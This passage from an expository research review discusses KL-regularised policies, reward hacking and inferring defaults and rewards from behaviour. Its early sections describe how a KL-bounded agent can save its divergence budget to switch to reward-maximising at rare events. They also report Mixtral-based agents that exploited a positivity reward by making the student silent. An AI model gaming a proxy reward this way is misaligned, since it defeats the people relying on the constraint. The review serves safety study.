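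If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator assigns a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰ to switching to reward-maximising when the event occurs. An agent can then make that switch with a total KL divergence of at most 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, including everything it does afterwards. It could follow the default closely until the event and save its KL budget for the switch.

More training data helps very little. As the data grows, an event has to be more complex to be new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous data sets.

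No computer could run an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a base language model. They trained an agent to play the teacher in a conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the agent's default. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive a separate program judged the reply to be.

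They first tried a constant penalty per token, but a weak penalty had no effect once the agent had found a good strategy, and a strong one stopped it from learning. They replaced it with a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing, because when the teacher is silent, Mixtral often makes the student silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing took the agent hardly any further from its default. With 20 nats, the agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which let them fit more replies into each conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and the student was not always silent.

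Cohen and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which teacher was better.

| Comparison | Judged better | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10-nat agent | Mixtral | 85% |
| Mixtral against 20-nat agent | Mixtral | 89% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent | 82% |

An agent allowed to diverge from the default by 10 nats can always do something that the default does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. If they are right, the agents' behaviour was further from humans' than from Mixtral's.

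They then doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. A low average per token can therefore hide a complete change in behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers track the total divergence.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore describe only agents that learned to exploit the reward, and don't show how often training at that budget produces such agents. The experiment also doesn't test the part of the theory that says the best way to maximise a reward is usually simple. Silence is a simple strategy, but it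 works here for reasons specific to this reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues replace the default with a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that could plausibly explain the person's behaviour, and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of those models. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The pessimistic imitator gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.8, and in the remaining 20% of cases a person chooses the action.

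If the set includes the correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, and it never does anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues can make the chance of omitting the correct model as small as they like, but reducing it requires a larger set and therefore more requests for help.

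The requests become rarer over time, but someone has to be available to answer them. Restricting the agent to what people might do also limits how far it can surpass them. The biggest obstacle is that nobody has found an efficient way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate one, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

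### Penalising other distances

Developers could also keep the default but measure distance from it differently. They could use the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event, or the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average ratio of new to default probability. The table compares them for three changes in how often a policy takes some action.

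| Change in probability | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 100% | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1 |
| From 1 in 22,000 to 100% | 10 | 1.0 | 22,000 |
| From 1 in 100 million to 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 |

If total variation from the default is capped, no outcome's probability can rise by more than the cap. When the true reward always lies between 0 and 1, a cap of 0.1 limits the loss to 0.1. But the agent may put that 0.1 of probability on something the default never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even if the default is the trusted person's own policy. A cap on KL divergence, however large, rules out actions the default never takes. A small KL divergence also keeps total variation small, because total variation is at most √(KL/2). At 10 nats this bound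 is useless because it exceeds 1, the largest value total variation can take.

For any quantity, the average under the new policy differs from the average under the default by at most √χ² times the quantity's standard deviation under the default, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the default. Suppose that under the default the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. This tail is heavy enough that a KL divergence of 0.01 places no limit on the average proxy reward. The standard deviation is only 0.87, however, so a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 limits the gain to 0.087. With the heavier tail of 1/t², the standard deviation is infinite, so the chi-squared bound no longer limits the gain either.

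*Correlated Proxies* (2024) turns this property into a guarantee about true reward. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the default. Measuring both in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is then at least

[gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r.

With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.37, but a proxy gain below 0.6 doesn't guarantee any true gain. A later paper that builds on this result, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), reports that the training method in *Correlated Proxies* sets the strength of its penalty at √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so the penalty is stronger when the proxy is less reliable. To use the method, developers have to estimate the correlation, which requires some measurements of the true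 reward.

The guarantee applies to both the situations a policy reaches and its actions in them. This matters because a small change in actions at a critical moment can lead to situations the default never reaches. *Correlated Proxies* reports that, in several simulated environments designed to encourage reward hacking, penalising changes in the situations reached gave higher true reward than penalising changes in actions alone. The chi-squared version of the penalty often did better than the KL version and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

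*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the chi-squared divergence to language models trained on a fixed set of comparisons. If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty weight is β, a KL penalty allows training to multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this limit to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

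They prove that their method, with a suitable β, comes close to matching any policy that the comparisons cover well. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1 + χ² for that policy. Standard methods with a KL penalty lack this guarantee and may need data that cover every policy the model could learn. The proof assumes that people's choices follow a standard statistical model and that the network can represent the best policy. The number of comparisons needed also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that developers do not know.

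A limit of about 11 on the whole conversation would have kept the silent teacher rare, if the default produces it once in 22,000 conversations. It would also hold back good answers that the default rarely gives. With a right-or-wrong reward and β = 0.1, a KL penalty allows a right answer that the default gives once in 10,000 attempts to reach a probability of 69%. Adding the chi-squared penalty would keep it near 0.1%. Both penalties depend only on how rare an answer is under the default and how highly the proxy scores it, so neither can block a rare exploit while allowing an equally rare right answer with the same score.

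## Inferring a default and a reward from observed behaviour

An observer sees only what an agent does, whether the agent is a person or a language model, and has to infer its default policy and reward from that behaviour.

### One policy, many explanations

Under the tilted policy, an action's log-probability is its log-probability under the default policy plus α times its reward, up to a constant. Observing the agent reveals only this sum, so any default that gives every action some probability can fit the observed behaviour exactly if the rewards are chosen to match.

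Suppose the restaurant customer orders soup 35% of the time, salad 27% and curry 37%. The four explanations below all use α = 1, and each triple gives the values for soup, salad and curry in that order.

| Explanation | Default | Rewards | Orders if the rewards double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of soup, likes curry best | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0, 1, 2 | 9%, 19%, 71% |
| No habit | 33% each | 0, −0.25, 0.05 | 37%, 22%, 41% |
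| Habit and nothing else | 35%, 27%, 37% | 0, 0, 0 | 35%, 27%, 37% |
| Habit of curry, likes soup best | 9%, 19%, 71% | 0, −1, −2 | 70%, 20%, 10% |

A friend ordering on her behalf should choose curry if the first explanation is right and soup if the last one is.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not usually the true one. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Any reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, because the planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

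Three absurd explanations come out about as short as any explanation can be. The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or wants to take exactly the actions they take, or hates those actions and always does what they hate most. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these add almost nothing to it. A sensible explanation also has to record where people go wrong, for example how far an irrelevant number sways the price they will pay, so it is probably longer. (Mindermann and Armstrong argue this last step informally and state it as a conjecture.)

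Preferring the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. In the free energy, reversing the signs of both α and U leaves their product unchanged, so a customer who pursues what she likes looks the same as one who pursues what she dislikes. Watching her in more restaurants might not reveal which she is. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation cannot supply.

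### Changing one term at a time

An observer who assumes the tilted formula can separate the default from the reward by doubling the rewards. This changes the log-odds between two dishes by α times the original difference in reward. Subtracting that change from the original log-odds gives the log-odds under the default. The last column of the table shows that each of the four explanations predicts a different response.

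The doubling method works only if the default and α stay the same when the stakes change. A customer with a fixed budget of nats would appear to act purely from habit. Participants in Dean and Neligh's experiments responded less to the stakes than a constant α implies, so an observer using this method would underestimate how much they cared about the reward and attribute too much of their behaviour to the default.

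Changing the time allowed is less informative. More time raises α, so comparing behaviour under two time limits shows which actions the agent chooses more often when it has longer, and hence the relative sizes of the rewards. The comparison does not reveal the default unless the observer knows how α depends on time or can cut the time almost to zero. Offering the same prize for every option reveals the default more directly, provided the agent cares only about the prize.

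None of these experiments determines the sign of the reward. To fix it, the observer has to assume that people prefer more money to less, which is a normative assumption, though an easy one to accept.

### Systems that learn what people want

Engineers face this problem when they build systems that infer preferences from behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption, Boltzmann rationality, which is the logit rule with no term for a habitual default. Reward models for language models usually use the two-option version, in which the probability of preferring one text to another depends only on the difference in their rewards.

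Given the customer's orders, such a system would choose the second row of the table. If the first row were true, the system would wrongly infer that she likes salad less than soup and hardly prefers curry to either.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as loss aversion and sensitivity to how a question is framed, which noise around the best choice cannot represent. They recommend models in which people make good use of limited mental resources. They acknowledge that a model flexible enough to learn any bias faces Mindermann and Armstrong's problem again.

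Many systems that use the Boltzmann model set α to 1 for everything a person does. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether this matters. They gave a real or simulated person a known reward function and fitted α by measuring how reliably the person's feedback followed it. They then used the fitted α to infer unknown rewards in small grid worlds from three types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and decisions about when to stop a robot.

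When simulated people were very noisy, the fitted α gave much better inferences than α = 1 and did nearly as well as the true α. Overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it. For example, if someone picks the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1, assuming α = 1 gives that mistake a probability of 27% under the true reward, so the true reward remains plausible. Assuming α = 5 gives it a probability of 0.7%, so a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward.

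They also simulated people with systematic biases. For short-sighted people, the fitted α was nearly the same whatever the reward, so a value measured on one task carried over to others. For people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, α varied more from reward to reward, and fitting it worked no better than setting α = 1.

In a user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Demonstrations were hard to give because the controls slipped, but people compared routes almost perfectly. Fitting α separately improved what the system learned from demonstrations, and helped most when the system could choose which type of feedback to request. The study is very small, but it gives a clear reason not to use one α for different kinds of choice. It also relied on telling people which reward to pursue, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.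 The fitted α cannot correct for a habit, because the model still has no default.

### A default of saying no

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, put the default back. Their assistant proposes changes to a piece of work, such as a program, and the user accepts or rejects each one. A large change may be excellent but take too much effort to check, so the user's default leans further towards rejection the larger the change is. The log-odds of acceptance are

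αΔV − b g(d),

where ΔV is the improvement in value, d the size of the change, g a function that increases with size, and b the strength of the default. (They write κ for α, and use α for what is b here.)

In one of their examples, α is 1, b is 0.5, g(d) is d², and a change of size d improves the work by d. The user accepts a change of size 1 about 62% of the time, size 2 half the time and size 3 only 18% of the time, although the last improves the work most. A single response reveals most about b when the change is of about size 3. Smaller changes hardly test the user's willingness to check, and the user almost always rejects much larger ones, so their response reveals little. Zhu and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions the most informative proposal is one the user will probably reject.

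One assistant planned two proposals ahead, taking into account what it would learn from the first response. In a simulated task with four possible goals and changes that were hard to check, it reached the user's preferred goal 51.5% of the time. An assistant that also learned about the individual user but planned only one step ahead did so 21.5% of the time, and one that knew the user's parameters from the start did so 99% of the time. When changes were easier to check, planning ahead gave no advantage.

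The assistant can separate habit from preference because it assumes that the default depends only on the size of the change and that the user's goal is one of a few known possibilities. Without those assumptions, a rejected proposal could equally reflect habit or dislike. The simulated users followed the same formula as the assistant's model of them, so the results show the value of such a model when it is correct, not whether real users behave this way.

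### Language models that favour likely text

For a language model, the obvious candidate for the default is its training to predict text. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for traces of this training in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), using tasks with only one right answer. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same however likely the message is, but *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives GPT-4's accuracy as 51% when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

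In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. On all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, it also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

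o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but sometimes used more tokens on the rare version. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but used far more tokens for the second letters. This resembles the behaviour of an agent that needs more resources to depart further from its default. Newer models have long since replaced o1-preview, so these results provide little evidence of how strong the effect is in current models.

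The tilted policy predicts the direction of the effect, because it multiplies the default odds of a right answer by e^α, but the size of the effect is harder to explain. GPT-4's two accuracies differ by only 1.9 nats in log-odds. If an unlikely message has ten words, each ten times less probable than those of an ordinary sentence, the default log-probabilities of the two messages differ by 23 nats. With the same competing wrong answers and the same α, a model that decodes the ordinary sentence half the time would almost never decode the unlikely one.

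The formula can fit only if the default already depends on the prompt, so that reading the cipher makes the right message more probable even before the reward is included. But then the general frequency of words in text no longer measures the default, so the observer has to estimate it another way.

### Defaults that come from the prompt

The prompt can also supply a default. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a bandit task, in which the player repeatedly chooses which of several buttons to press without knowing their average rewards. The prompt listed earlier presses and their rewards, with one button repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time.

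Training the small model on reward reduced its habit of pressing the button that appeared most often in the prompt. With up to ten repetitions in the prompt, the share of presses on that button fell from 70% to 35%, but it remained high after many repetitions. The habit looks like the default in policy compression, where an agent leans towards its most frequent actions, except that the model takes the frequencies from the prompt rather than its own past. Changing the list in the prompt changes the default, so this description can be tested only if we decide in advance how prompts determine defaults.

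The larger model also often failed to press the button it had correctly identified. Schmied and colleagues asked it to calculate a score for each button, combining its average payoff with a bonus for being little tried, and then to press the button with the highest score. It identified the right button in 87% of cases. Of those cases, it pressed that button in only 21%, and in 58% it pressed the best button among those it had already tried.

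With a uniform default, no positive α can produce this pattern, because a tilted policy always gives the highest-scoring action the most probability. The model's default may have favoured familiar buttons, or the model may have been pursuing immediate payoffs instead of the score. When the researchers had it try every button at the start, its results came close to those of the scoring rule, as expected under either explanation.

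### Knowing the best action without taking it

Researchers call this failure the knowing-doing gap, and its size varies widely between models. In a similar test with three buttons, *PaperGuide* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5-7B reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and pressed the right button in 41.6% of those steps. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) traced most errors to the step between recognising that a tool is needed and calling it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games earned less than they would have by responding optimally to their own beliefs about the situation.

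Deliberation can almost close the gap between how often models recognise the need for a tool without calling it and how often they make the reverse error. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), this gap was 42.58 percentage points for a version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly and 1.96 points for the version that reasons first. We would expect this if reasoning raises α.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the formula itself. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, navigate a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They fitted a Boltzmann policy with a uniform default to the model's 3,194 moves to infer how much it valued each position. On positions left out of the fit, the inferred values predicted 29.2% of the moves the model made when forced to answer immediately and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning.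 Guessing among the four directions would give 25%. They fixed α at 1 and fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the better prediction after reasoning does not show that reasoning raised α while the values stayed the same.

They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a choice. The probability of the move that the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. A steadily rising α would also fit this increase, but it cannot explain why the model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. If the default and rewards are fixed, the log-probability of each move is linear in α, apart from a term that all the moves share. With four moves, the preferred move can then change at most three times as α rises. The model's default or its estimate of the rewards must therefore have changed as it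 reasoned.

Language models made errors in both directions on a longer task. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), they managed an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as a congested port, came and went. Deb and Krishnan scored each model's costs on a scale where 0 is a simple restocking rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is a program that draws the correct inferences from the same information. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. But their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two did worse than the simple rule.

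An agent that stays too close to a default of routine ordering should respond too weakly to problems it has noticed. The models showed some sign of this. In runs with lasting problems, each ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the bad weeks it had diagnosed correctly. But the two lowest-scoring models ran out least often in such weeks, and Deb and Krishnan found signs that these two spent more on protection than it saved. A low α with a routine default does not explain such overreaction. A default of overreacting could, but it would have to be inferred from evidence other than these orders.

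### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Some researchers use the fit of a tilted policy as a measure in its own right. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call a system goal-directed towards a reward to the extent that pursuit of that reward predicts its behaviour. They choose the α that predicts best and compare its predictions with random guessing. The score is

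KL(π‖uniform) − KL(π‖best tilted policy),

where π is the observed policy and the tilted policies have a uniform default.

Suppose cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always moves towards it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since α may be negative. Changing the units of the reward does not affect the score, because α adjusts to compensate. In tests on a small grid with a cliff, the score fell towards zero as the researchers made the policy more random.

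With a uniform default, a habit can look like a goal. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, a mouse that always turns right without looking gets it that often and scores 0.37 nats. This is nearly twice the score of the mouse in the original example, which looks and follows the cheese 80% of the time. If the default were the mouse's habit of turning right, its score would be zero. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also needs a baseline, because it compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other.

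For language models, choosing the reward is also difficult. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the reward may depend on its own actions, so scoring a model on the text it writes would reveal little. The observer has to specify an effect in the world that the model might be pursuing. If developers publish the base model, its probabilities for the same prompt could replace the uniform default. The score would then count only the behaviour that the reward predicts better than the base model does.

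*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities, without relying on the tilted policy. The score is 0 for random behaviour and 1 for the performance the model would reach if it did each part of the task as well as it does that part alone. In one task, a model had to measure blocks with an imprecise ruler and stack the tallest two. All eight models tested took fewer measurements per block than when measuring was the whole task, and most built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed.

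The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests a lasting difference between them. But several got full marks on one task and fell short on others, so no single number described a model's performance on all four. None of the eight was a reasoning model, because the reasoning models the researchers tried often made up the results of their own actions.

With the same blocks and the same task, Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. In terms of the free energy, the prompt may have changed the model's α, its default or the reward it was pursuing, and we can't tell which from the towers alone.
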